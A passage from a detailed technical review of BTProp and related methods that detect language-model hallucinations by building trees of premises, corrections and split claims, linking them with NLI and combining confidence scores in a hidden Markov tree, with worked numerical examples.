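In the freezing example, the model scored claim 1 at 0.99, but when asked to judge the claim and explain its judgment, it rejected the claim and argued against it. So the premise prompt can lead the model to reject a false claim despite a high confidence score. If the model accepts the false claim at this step too, no contradictory premise enters the tree.

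Maieutic prompting avoids this by always requesting explanations for both why a statement is true and why it is false. Given the statement that a war cannot have a tie and the opening "True, because", GPT-3 generated the explanation that every war has a victor and a loser. Jung and colleagues sampled three explanations for each side. Beneath each explanation that needed more checking, they generated one reason for it and one against, which allows up to 6 + 12 = 18 claims below the root. They then pruned every branch that did not lead to a consistently judged claim, meaning one where the model accepted either the claim or its negation, but not both. A reason on which the model contradicted itself could therefore affect the result only if a consistently judged claim lay beneath it.

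Jung and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-3 wrote explanations without being assigned a side. Accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions, fell from 72.5% to 68.4%. This is the closest to a direct test of the worry about BTProp, but GPT-3 explained before deciding in that version, whereas in BTProp the judgment comes first, which could well make the premises more one-sided.

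More recent systems build whole trees from opposing arguments. Freedman and colleagues have a model write an argument for and an argument against each claim, score both, and combine the scores by a fixed formula. Their method verified claims about as accurately as ordinary prompting. One of their examples suggests that requiring arguments on both sides can produce weak ones that the model still scores highly. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model gave 0.85 to the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to the opposing argument, which began by pointing to a lack of precise historical records.

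In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add a contest between the arguments. One model writes the arguments, and a judge model compares each supporting argument with each opposing one and picks the more persuasive. They tested how well the method verifies short statements made from medical exam questions and two general question sets, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA. The results therefore don't show how well ART would find errors in long answers. The table averages their accuracy figures over the three datasets, with one argument on each side. The four smaller models are Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two from the Llama 3 family.

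| Method | Four smaller models (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.2 | 79.5 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning written out with the answer) | 62.4 | 80.1 |
| ART, each model judging its own arguments | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| ART, Llama 3.3 70B judging | 67.6 | 74.7 |

When the smaller models judged their own arguments, arguing opposing sides made them almost no more accurate than answering a direct question. Using a separate judge added about eight points. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to "self-affirmation bias", a model's tendency to approve of its own output. That may be part of the reason, but the judge was also by far the largest model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using a separate judge and how much from using a stronger one. Llama 3.3 70B did better when asked the question directly than it did in either role in a tree. For anyone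 who can run that model, ART is less accurate than asking directly, but it produces a set of arguments that a reader can inspect and dispute.

*MArgE* (2025) deals with the first opinion differently. Several models each build a tree of arguments, with up to three under each claim, and a separate model scores the arguments. In one configuration the root gets a fixed score of 0.5, so only the arguments can change the verdict. However, each model decides how many arguments to write and on which side, so a model that accepts a false claim can still write three arguments in its favor. The other models protect against this error if they disagree.

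On this evidence, BTProp's premises probably lean toward the model's first opinion, and asking for arguments on both sides is a sensible change. But that won't be enough if the same model also judges how good the arguments in the tree are.

### Corrections

Corrections avoid the true-or-false question altogether. BTProp generates them in three steps:

1. The model writes a question about the key fact in the claim. For the claim that water's freezing point on Everest can be as low as −40°C, the question would ask what the freezing point there is.
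2. BTProp samples five answers to that question. Sampling includes some randomness, so the answers can differ.
3. For each answer, the model rewrites the claim to fit. If an answer already agrees with the claim, the wording stays as it was.

This can work because recognizing an answer and producing one are different tests. GPT-3.5 assigned a confidence of 0.97 to a sentence giving Afigbo's dates as 1941–2006. But the three corrections in the tree give them as 1937–2006, 1937–2009 and 1937–2003. All three contradict the original claim, so BTProp lowers the probability of that claim and of the root.

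Hou and colleagues describe the three corrections as different statements about the date of death. The birth year is the stronger clue, because all three corrections change it from 1941 to 1937. The death years were plainly guesses, and one of them, 2006, matches the original claim.

The tree detects the error but would be a poor guide to the right dates. BTProp assigns every correction a score of 1 to save queries. When Hou and colleagues did ask the model for scores, 1937–2006 got 0.97, the same as the original error, while the correct dates, 1937–2009, got 0.91 and 1937–2003 got 0.88. A correction in the tree is therefore evidence that the model is uncertain, but a program could not rely on it to repair the text.

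Corrections fail when the model makes the same mistake every time. All five answers then match the false claim, and the rewritten versions repeat it. Since each has a score of 1, they add support for the error.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as it does. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Corrections can therefore expose a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

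Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two sorts of error separately. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true, much as BTProp does to get its confidence scores, did better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, but still much worse than it did on errors that varied. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly reports that, across 16 models, detection scores were more closely related to whether an answer stayed the same under different prompts than to whether it was correct.

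Neither study tested BTProp, and its main experiments avoid the worst case. They used text that another model had written, so the model giving the corrections had not made the original mistake. Hou and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B check biographies it had written itself, and BTProp still reached an AUROC of 76.5, compared with 67.7 for the model's plain confidence scores.

A second model could answer the correction question instead. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. Tan and colleagues used this difference to train a detector that uses the internal activity of both models, which improved detection of self-consistent errors. Sampling two or three of the five answers from a different model would be enough to try the same idea in a tree, without access to either model's internal activity.

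### Choosing a strategy for each claim

When the root can't be split, BTProp gives the model a list of rules and examples and has it choose between premises and corrections. When the root can be split, the model makes that choice for each resulting claim.

The published trees suggest that the method usually generates corrections for claims with a value that can be replaced, such as Afigbo's dates, and premises for causal claims, such as why water freezes, which have no single value to ask about. The Everest tree has both premises and a correction under one claim, which this procedure wouldn't produce, so it is probably best read as an illustration of the strategies.

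BTProp expands premises until the tree reaches its maximum depth, but it never expands a correction, because a correction is nearly the same sentence as its parent and its children would mostly repeat the parent's other children. Splitting only the root also keeps the tree small, but it relies on the model to write atomic premises, which it does not always do. In one tree, a premise combines the claims that Linux is the foundation of Android and that Android is the most widely used mobile operating system, so both get a single score.

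A deeper tree would probably add little. In maieutic prompting, accuracy on Com2Sense was 61.3% with one level of explanations, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. Jung and colleagues attributed the plateau to explanations drifting off topic as the tree deepened. Widening the tree also stopped helping at three explanations per side, because further samples overlapped with those already in the tree.

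Wadhwa and colleagues found that trees with one layer and two arguments per side beat trees with two layers and one argument per side in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 7 to 21 points. Some of that gap is probably specific to ART, which weakens the result as evidence against deep trees in general. When they scored trees of the same two shapes with the formula from Freedman and colleagues, the shapes differed by less than five points in either direction.

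### What each strategy contributes

Hou and colleagues measured the strategies separately on FELM-Science, the science portion of the FELM benchmark, with GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Children generated by | AUROC | Difference from no tree |
|---|---|---|
| All three strategies | 79.1 | +3.6 |
| Corrections only | 77.4 | +1.9 |
| No tree (confidence in the root alone) | 75.5 | 0 |
| Premises only | 70.2 | −5.3 |
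| Splitting only | 67.9 | −7.6 |

Trees built only by splitting statements, or only by asking for premises, performed worse than asking the model about the original sentence alone.

The result for splitting makes sense because the root is true only if every part is true, so each part is another chance for a wrong score to make a correct statement look false. Splitting also adds no new information about the false part, as the Afigbo scores show. Premises do add information, but they also introduce the model's bias toward its initial judgment, true statements that it scores too low, and reasons that aren't quite relevant to the claim.

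It is harder to explain why adding two harmful strategies to corrections improves the result. The most likely reason is that splitting prepares claims for correction. A question about the "key fact" in the whole Afigbo sentence might have been about where he taught, but once the dates are a separate claim, the question has to be about them. Premises are useful for claims that contain no value to correct, and in the full system the model can use them only for those. But the full system beats corrections alone by only 1.7 points, on one dataset and with one model that is several generations old, so the exact benefit of combining the strategies is less well supported than the ranking of corrections above premises.

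None of these five versions requests premises both for and against every claim. Testing one that does would show how much of the loss from premises comes from the way BTProp prompts for them.

### Linux and the vague claim

Correct premises can also mislead. Hou and colleagues report a failure on the statement that Linux adoption has been relatively limited compared with Windows and macOS. The dataset labels this statement true, but the model gave it a probability of only 0.37. BTProp then generated the premises that Linux powers a significant share of the world's servers and that it is the foundation of Android. Below the Android premise, it added that Android is built on the Linux kernel. All three premises are correct and scored 0.99, but they suggest that Linux is widely used, so they lowered the probability of the original statement still further.

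Everything in this tree worked except the statement at the top. Linux adoption is limited on desktop computers but not on servers and phones. Hou and colleagues suggest that the claim is too vague to have a definite label, which seems right. Further reasoning beneath it would not settle which reading the writer meant, and a correction would not help either, because "limited" has no value to replace. The claim has to be repaired earlier, by adding "on desktop computers" if the surrounding text supports it, or by setting it aside as ambiguous, as Claimify does.

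The tree diagram labels these premises "supportive", although they oppose the root. Either the model treated the claim as true and then unintentionally generated premises against it, or the label is a mistake. The label doesn't affect BTProp's result, because a separate program determines how each premise relates to its parent.

Jung and colleagues had the same difficulty with maieutic prompting. Six raters read the explanations that the method had accepted as true for 100 questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. For the wrongly answered questions, 42% of these explanations were entirely factual, and 23% were fully helpful for reaching the correct answer. In many of these cases the question had no clear answer, and the explanations reasonably supported an answer that the dataset counted as wrong. Some of a tree's apparent errors are therefore disagreements with the dataset's label,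 and a tester can find them only by reading the claims.

### Facts in the neighborhood

Premises and corrections must both be logically related to the claim, but recent work suggests that looser connections may also be informative. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily misleading context changes answers that a model otherwise gets right every time. When asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model consistently gave the correct answer, Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading a discussion in which other agents agreed on Palis. Among 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, misleading context cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

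Xu and colleagues linked each fact to about eight neighboring facts to predict which answers would hold. The neighbors included prerequisites, consequences and associated facts. Another language model drafted them, and they went through screening, verification and expert annotation. A fact's score is the share of samples in which the model gets it right, multiplied by the geometric mean of the same share for its neighbors. For example, if a model always gets a fact right and gets its two neighbors right in 90% and 40% of samples, the fact's score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

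They then compared the facts scoring in the top and bottom 35%, using only those that the model had initially answered consistently and correctly. In one test with a single piece of misleading context, Qwen2.5's accuracy dropped by 16.0 points on high-scoring facts and 25.7 points on low-scoring ones. The other three models also did better on their high-scoring facts. Repeated sampling alone could not have separated the two groups, since the model had answered nearly all of these questions perfectly.

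BTProp would discard many of these neighbors. A claim about where Viana has worked neither entails nor contradicts the claim about his vice-presidency, so the tree doesn't link the two. Yet a model that can describe his career accurately is probably less likely to confuse him with a colleague, and a detector could use that.

However, the score can't detect hallucinations in its current form, because computing it requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbors, which a detector doesn't have. The experiment also measured how well correct answers hold up under pressure, so it didn't test whether a model that knows the answers to the neighboring questions is less likely to be wrong in the first place. Testing this would require running the same comparison on a mixture of true and false claims, with the neighbors checked against documents or scored by the model itself.

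## Linking each child claim to its parent

A generated claim affects the verdict on the root only through its link to its parent. The link determines what the child being true or false implies about the parent. BTProp uses one joint link for all the claims split from a sentence, and a separate link for each premise or correction.

### Joint links and individual links

After a split, the parent is true exactly when all its children are true, so a single false child refutes it. The parent can still be false when one child is true, since John Russell Reynolds could have been born in London without attending Eton. BTProp doesn't test this link. Hou and colleagues assume it holds "by construction", because the splitting prompt asks for claims that together match the sentence. Eliav and colleagues use the same rule to check a sentence against a source text, counting the sentence as supported only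 if the source entails every sub-claim.

The model writes each premise or correction separately, so BTProp links each one to the parent by itself. There are four possible relations:

- Equivalence: the parent and the child entail each other.
- Entailment: the parent entails the child, but the child doesn't entail the parent.
- Reverse entailment: the child entails the parent, but the parent doesn't entail the child.
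- Contradiction: the parent and the child cannot both be true.

### From two NLI results to one relation

BTProp uses an NLI model to find the relation between a child claim and its parent. The model labels a pair of sentences "neutral" when the first neither entails nor contradicts the second. The order of the sentences matters. For example, "It happened in the 1920s" entails "it happened in the early 20th century", but not the reverse. BTProp therefore runs the model twice for each child, once with the parent first and once with the child first, and looks up the relation that matches the pair of results.

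The table applies this to the parent "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891", with the results an accurate NLI model should return.

| Child | Parent first | Child first | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie relocated to Paris in 1891 | Entailment | Entailment | Equivalence |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in the 1890s | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in November 1891 | Neutral | Entailment | Reverse entailment |
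| Marie Curie did not move to Paris until 1895 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Neutral | Neutral | None (BTProp discards the child) |

BTProp records a contradiction if the NLI model predicts one in either direction. Contradiction is symmetric in logic, so if the model predicts it in only one direction, one of its two predictions is wrong. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its NLI model labelled 5,339 pairs contradictory in one order, and 92.8% of those contradictory in the other order too. The model also predicted that A entails C in 97.0% of the 4,863 chains where it had predicted that A entails B and B entails C. Both tests measure consistency, so a model could pass them and still get the relations wrong.

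In *Atomic-SNLI (2026)*, four NLI models labeled between 90.6% and 91.7% of single-fact pairs correctly, a slightly smaller share than for whole sentences. BTProp needs two correct labels for each child, one in each direction. If errors in the two directions were unrelated, a model with 91% accuracy would get both right for about 83% of children (0.91 × 0.91). The errors probably coincide to some extent, which would make the figure higher. But the test is based on SNLI, an older collection of sentences about everyday scenes in photographs, and claims about air pressure and freezing points may well be harder to label.

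Dong and colleagues use almost the same mapping as BTProp, but apply it to short answers sampled for one question. Their results suggest that one-way entailment is worth recording. Semantic entropy groups answers only if they mean the same, so it treats "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as a disagreement. Their method counts the first as entailing the second. It improved AUROC over semantic entropy by up to 7.1%, with the largest gains on questions whose answers were related in this way. A correction in a claim tree can also be vaguer or more precise than its parent, so recording one-way entailment should be useful there too.

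### Evidence that falls short of entailment

Many good reasons for a claim neither entail nor contradict it. For example, BTProp's prompt includes a request for premises that support the claim that renewable energy will lower global greenhouse gas emissions. The first sample answer is that renewable sources produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. This premise is relevant, but it doesn't entail the claim, because total emissions could still rise for other reasons, and the claim doesn't entail the premise. A strict NLI model would label the pair neutral in both directions, so BTProp would discard a premise given as a good example in its prompt.

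A looser NLI model might label the pair an entailment, which keeps the premise but overstates how strongly it supports the other claim. None of BTProp's four relations fits a statement that only makes another more or less likely. *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI (2024)*, a study of news text, defines one such relation, "factual undermining", in which the truth of one sentence makes another less likely. A tree could use a relation like this, but someone would have to estimate how much the likelihood changes.

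### Turning a relation into probabilities

BTProp converts each relation into transition probabilities, which give the chance that the child is true when the parent is true and when the parent is false. If the relation doesn't determine one of these probabilities, Hou and colleagues set it to 0.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others and show how likely the parent would be to be true, starting from an even chance, if we knew for certain whether the child was true.

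| Relation | Chance child is true if parent is true | Chance child is true if parent is false | Parent's probability if child is true | Parent's probability if child is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entailment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reverse entailment | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

The 0.67 for entailment is the share of cases with a true child in which the parent is also true. Both are true in half of all cases, and only the child is true in another quarter (0.5 × 0.5), so the share is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

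We can apply these numbers to the earlier example about stars. If the child that follows from the root is certainly true and the child that contradicts it is certainly false, each doubles the odds on the root. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8.

Hou and colleagues chose the 0.5 rather than measuring it, and it is too high for many corrections. If Curie did not move to Paris in 1891, the chance that she moved in a particular other year is well below one half, unless the model that suggested that year is reliable on this question.

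The contradiction row has a different problem when the child is the exact negation of the parent. If "spiders do not give live birth" is false, then "spiders give live birth" must be true, but the table raises the parent's probability only to 0.67. BTProp uses the same relation for exact opposites, one of which must be true, and for conflicting dates, which can all be wrong.

### The rule for claims from a split

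When BTProp splits a claim into m child claims, it needs the probability of each combination of true and false children, given whether the parent is true. If the parent is true, every child is true. If the parent is false, at least one child is false, which rules out only the combination where all the children are true. BTProp gives each of the other combinations a probability of 1/(2^m − 1).

With two children and an even chance for the root, the combinations are as follows.

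| Children | If root is true | If root is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the first true | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Only the second true | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Both false | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The first child is true in the top two rows, so its starting probability is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The second child also starts at 2/3. The children start higher than the root because a false sentence can contain true claims. With three children, each starts at 5/7, or about 0.71, and this probability approaches 0.75 as the number of children grows. The root starts at 0.5 regardless of how many claims it contains. If each child independently started at 0.5, a sentence with four claims would start at 1/16.

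Individual links would not work for a split. Each child follows from its parent, so BTProp would record two entailments. Even if the parent were false, the table for individual links would give a 0.25 probability that both children are true. Confirming both would therefore raise the root's probability only to 0.8, although the sentence contains nothing else that could be false. The joint rule would raise it to 1.

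Hou and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that the remaining combinations are equally likely. For a false sentence with four claims, this implies an average of 2.1 false claims and only a 27% chance (4/15) that exactly one is false. But a sentence in a biography can easily get one date wrong and everything else right, as the one about Adiele Afigbo did. Anyone with labeled atomic facts, such as those from the FActScore study, could count how many facts are usually false in a false sentence and use those frequencies instead.

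### How often the links hold

The joint link depends on a language model splitting a claim correctly. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 graphs. The graphs concern tasks that AI agents carry out, such as fixing software, rather than statements about the world. Each graph starts from the claim that the agent succeeded and divides it into conditions that must all hold.

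For example, a successful bug fix might require that "the reported bug has been resolved" and that "no new defects were introduced". The model can also restate a general claim in terms of the task, so the first condition might become the claim that the modified loop processes every intended item exactly once.

King and colleagues ran four checks on these links:

- Sufficiency: the children together entail the parent. If they don't, every child can be true while the parent is false, and an error gets through.
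- Necessity: the parent entails each child. If it doesn't, a false child can sink a true parent.
- Faithful restatement: the general claim and its specific version entail each other.
- Non-redundancy: no child entails or contradicts another child of the same parent.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, a smaller open model, each built 50 of the sampled graphs for each of three benchmarks. Both models and Gemini-3.6 Flash then judged all the graphs. The table gives the average share of checks that a graph passed, from the strictest judge to the most lenient.

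| Check | Benchmark | Graphs by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graphs by Qwen-3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 0.92–0.99 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Sufficiency | SkillsBench (long tasks) | 0.85–0.92 | 0.68–0.79 |
| Necessity | EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) | 0.65–0.80 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Faithful restatement | All three | 0.37–0.75 | 0.14–0.59 |
| Non-redundancy | All three | 0.81–0.96 | 0.77–0.97 |

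The models were better at covering everything the parent claim required (sufficiency) than at leaving out what it didn't require (necessity) or at faithful restatement. In a hallucination detector, this pattern would produce more false alarms than missed errors.

The judges often disagreed about the same graphs. They scored the restatements in GPT-5.6 Sol's office graphs at 0.37, 0.65 and 0.74, so some of the apparent faults may be mistakes by a judge. The judges showed little sign of favoring their own work, since Qwen was usually the strictest judge of Qwen's graphs.

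The restatement scores matter least for BTProp, which has no restatement step. The sufficiency and necessity scores are more relevant, but they probably exaggerate the problem, because a model that divides "the agent succeeded" has to work out what success requires, whereas a model that splits a sentence only has to separate the claims already in it. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol is far more recent than the models Hou and colleagues used, and it still failed 20% to 35% of the necessity checks. The assumption that a split is correct by construction should therefore be tested separately.

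### What one wrong link does

A wrong link can turn good evidence for a claim into evidence against it. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives a confidence of at least 0.9 both to "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" and to the child claim that she moved there in November 1891. Given the noise that Hou and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5's scores, the parent's score alone gives it a 0.67 probability of being true. Adding the child with the correct link, reverse entailment, raises this to 0.75. If the NLI model labels the link a contradiction instead, the probability falls to 0.57. Better-calibrated confidence scores would not solve this problem, because the wrong link lowers the parent's probability further when the child's score is more reliable.

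BTProp's failure on Linux was probably of this kind. If the root refers to desktop computers, the premise about servers is neutral and BTProp should have discarded it. The model's score of 0.37 for the root corresponds to a probability of 0.33. One contradicting child with a score of 0.99 lowers that to 0.25, and a second such child lowers it to 0.18.

The damage can be greater in a system that multiplies the scores of child claims, as King and colleagues do. In one office task, an agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and finished successfully. The graph linked the rejected entry, but not the correction, to the claim that the agent had followed policy. That claim scored 0.10, and the task scored 0.08. If the claim had scored 0.95, the task would have scored about 0.76.

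BTProp allows for errors in the confidence scores but treats every NLI label as certain, so a label that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives has the same effect as one with a probability near 1. *FactReasoner* instead weights each relation by the probability the relation model gives it. If a passage entails a claim with probability 0.8, the combination in which the passage is true and the claim is false gets a weight of 0.2 rather than being ruled out, and every other combination gets 0.8.

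In one example, a passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Both passages come from a source considered 99% reliable, and the claim's probability comes out at 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises it to 0.59. *FactCorrector (2026)*, which corrects long answers, uses the same weighted links and also ignores neutral pairs. BTProp could adopt weighted links by replacing the zeros in its transition table with small probabilities.

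### Relations that do not fit in a tree

Each claim in a tree has only one parent, though it may be relevant to several claims. In the tree about water at high elevations, one premise is that raising the pressure lowers the freezing point but reducing the pressure does not. Its parent is the claim that low pressure contributes to water freezing at lower temperatures. The premise also counts against the neighboring claim that water at high elevations can freeze below 0°C, but the tree cannot record that second link. FactReasoner can link one passage to several claims, and the graphs by King and colleagues can link one piece of evidence to several claims.

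A tree also has no links between siblings. BTProp treats premises and corrections as independent once the truth of the parent is fixed, so it counts the same evidence twice when two premises make the same point. If a parent and a contradicting premise both score at least 0.9, the parent has a 0.57 probability of being true. Adding a second premise that only rewords the first lowers this to 0.47.

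Corrections can instead exclude one another. At most one of the three corrections to Afigbo's dates can be true, but BTProp does not account for this. If the original dates are wrong, it gives each correction a 0.5 chance of being true, and half of the total probability goes to combinations in which two or three are true.

The joint rule for a split has a similar gap. "The world's largest desert is Antarctica" entails "Antarctica is larger than the Sahara", so the first cannot be true while the second is false. Yet when the parent is false, the rule gives that combination a probability of 1/3. King and colleagues point out that this overlap affects the probabilities but not the logic, since the parent is still true exactly when all its children are.

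Because each claim has only one parent, BTProp can combine the scores exactly in one pass from the leaves to the root. Links between siblings create loops, which generally make an exact calculation harder, and FactReasoner uses an approximate method. For repeated premises, it takes less computation to run the NLI model on each pair of siblings before scoring and drop one of any two that are equivalent. Five premises require ten comparisons, each in both directions. Rival corrections should all stay in the tree, but their parent could have a joint rule that allows at most one of them to be true.

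## Scoring a tree from the model's own confidence

A linked tree still needs a score for every claim and a way to combine the scores that accounts for the model's confidence in false statements.

### Reading a score

BTProp's confidence score is the probability of "True" as the model's next word, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The division adjusts for the probability that goes to other openings, such as "The" or "It". If "True" has 0.30, "False" has 0.10 and other words share the remaining 0.60, the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The score would also be 0.75 if the two words had only 0.003 and 0.001, even though the model would then almost never begin its answer with either one.

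Researchers usually call this score P(True). It comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which a model answered a question and then judged whether its own answer was true. The paper warned that a model may find its own answers harder to judge than statements written by people, because its answers can be close to the limit of what it can tell apart. This warning also applies to BTProp's premises.

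These models tend to give high scores. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) used the same ratio with "Yes" and "No" and found that models leaned toward "Yes" on simple logic problems. They leaned toward "No" when the problem was about what must be the case, so the bias also depends on the wording.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the average gap between P(True) and accuracy for six chat models, using each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The gap ranged from 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.02 to 0.19 for the same models before they were trained as chat assistants. The models were also, on average, 15.8 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when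 it appeared in the user's message. BTProp uses the better arrangement, with the claim in the prompt.

Some providers hide the probabilities of individual words, but a program can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Studies disagree about which score is better calibrated. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers. BTProp could use either score if someone first measures how that score behaves on true and false statements.

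Corrections are the exception, with a fixed score of 1. Hou and colleagues reason that the model has already given the answer it believes, and they report that skipping the question doesn't make detection worse. The score gives every correction the same fixed weight as evidence, as explained below, but doesn't mean that BTProp treats the correction as certainly true.

### Truth values below, scores above

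BTProp combines the scores with a hidden Markov tree, a probability model with two layers. The lower layer has one unknown for each claim, which is whether the claim is in fact true. The upper layer has the confidence scores, which BTProp can observe. Two rules connect them:

- Whether a claim is true depends directly only on whether its parent is true, with one joint rule for all the claims split from the same sentence.
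- A claim's score depends only on whether that claim is true.

Engineers developed this kind of model for signals and images. In *Edge Detection using Stationary Wavelet Transform, HMM, and EM algorithm* (2020), for example, the observed values describe an image's detail at different scales, and the unknown state behind each value depends on the state at the next scale up. BTProp keeps the structure and replaces the image values with confidence scores.

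The model needs three sets of probabilities. Before using any scores, BTProp gives the root an even chance of being true. The transition probabilities follow from the logical links. The emission probabilities are how likely each score is when a claim is true and when it is false, and they have to come from labeled data.

### How true and false sentences score

Hou and colleagues estimated the emission probabilities from the first 120 examples of Wikibio-GPT3, about half of a collection of biographies written by GPT-3 with a label for each sentence. They divided GPT-3.5's scores into five ranges and counted how many true and false sentences fell into each. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the probability that a claim is true, given a prior probability of 50% and no evidence except its own score.

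| Confidence score | Share of true sentences | Share of false sentences | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or more | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

(The paper's text gives 0.65 as the probability that a false statement scores 0.95. Its table gives 0.32, and 0.65 is the figure for true statements.)

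A score of 0.95 therefore becomes a probability of only 0.67. Scores in all the other ranges, even 0.7 to 0.9, count against a claim because false sentences received them more often than true ones. As a result, the probability jumps from 0.38 at a score of 0.89 to 0.67 at a score of 0.90. Scores of 0.7 to 0.9 also give a slightly lower probability than scores of 0.4 to 0.7, probably by chance, since few sentences fell into either range.

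Corrections have their own emission probabilities, 0.8 if the correction is true and 0.2 if it is false. This 4 to 1 ratio makes a correction fairly strong evidence, compared with about 2 to 1 for a claim that the model scored at 0.99.

### Working up from the leaves

The most direct way to find the root's probability is to list every combination of true and false claims, calculate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of those in which the root is true. A tree of six claims has 64 combinations, and each further claim doubles the number. According to an MIT handout on belief propagation, probability models in general have the same problem, but a tree allows a shortcut because its branches don't connect to one another.

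The shortcut keeps two numbers for each claim. Call a claim and everything beneath it a branch. Then:

- bT is the probability of all the scores in the branch if the claim is true.
- bF is the probability of all the scores in the branch if the claim is false.

For a leaf, bT and bF are its two emission probabilities. For a parent, bT is its own emission probability multiplied by the probability of everything beneath it, both given that the parent is true. bF is the same product given that the parent is false.

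Each premise and each correction has its own link, so each contributes its own factor. If a child contradicts its parent and the parent is true, the child must be false, so the factor is the child's bF. If the parent is false, BTProp gives the child an equal chance of being true or false, so the factor is (bT + bF) / 2.

For claims split from a sentence, BTProp multiplies the children's bT values together if the parent is true. If the parent is false, it averages over every combination except the one in which all the children are true. For two children, a and c, the combinations come from multiplying out two brackets:

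(aT + aF) × (cT + cF) = aT·cT + aT·cF + aF·cT + aF·cF

Subtracting the first term on the right, in which both children are true, and dividing by 3 gives the average. For m children the result is

[product of all (bT + bF) − product of all bT] / (2^m − 1)

With ten children, this replaces a sum of 1,023 terms with two products. Repeating the same steps at each level gives the root a probability of bT / (bT + bF), because the root started at an even chance.

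This is the upward half of the upward–downward algorithm, a standard method that *A hybrid scheme for encoding audio signal using hidden Markov models* (2013) credits to Crouse and collaborators. The audio scheme used a later variant with better numerical accuracy, which matters when a tree has thousands of values and the products become extremely small. BTProp's trees are too small to need this variant.

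### A worked example

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1893 and studied physics there. She actually moved in 1891, but the model gives the sentence a confidence score of 0.95.

**The root alone.** The emission probabilities are 0.65 and 0.32, so the root's probability is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67.

**Two claims from a split.** The children are that Curie moved to Paris in 1893 and that she studied physics in Paris. Both also score 0.95. If the root is true, the probability of the children's scores is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. If the root is false, it is (0.97 × 0.97 − 0.4225) / 3 = 0.1728. Including the root's own score gives

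- bT = 0.65 × 0.4225 = 0.2746
- bF = 0.32 × 0.1728 = 0.0553

The root's probability rises to 0.2746 / 0.3299 = 0.83 because two high scores are about 2.4 times as likely under a true root as under a false one.

The next step in BTProp is to ask the model when Curie moved to Paris. The sampled answers produce three corrections, which give the year as 1890, 1891 and 1892. All three contradict the claim that she moved in 1893. If that claim is true, each correction is false and contributes 0.2. If the claim is false, each contributes (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. The table shows the full calculation.

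| Claim | bT | bF |
|---|---|---|
| Each correction | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1893 | 0.65 × 0.2³ = 0.0052 | 0.32 × 0.5³ = 0.04 |
| Curie studied physics in Paris | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Root | 0.65 × 0.0052 × 0.65 = 0.0022 | 0.32 × (0.0452 × 0.97 − 0.0034) / 3 = 0.0043 |

The root's probability is now 0.34, because the root needs both children to be true and the corrections have made one of them doubtful. The physics claim is unchanged. The root would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.72 with one correction, to 0.55 with two, and to 0.08 with five.

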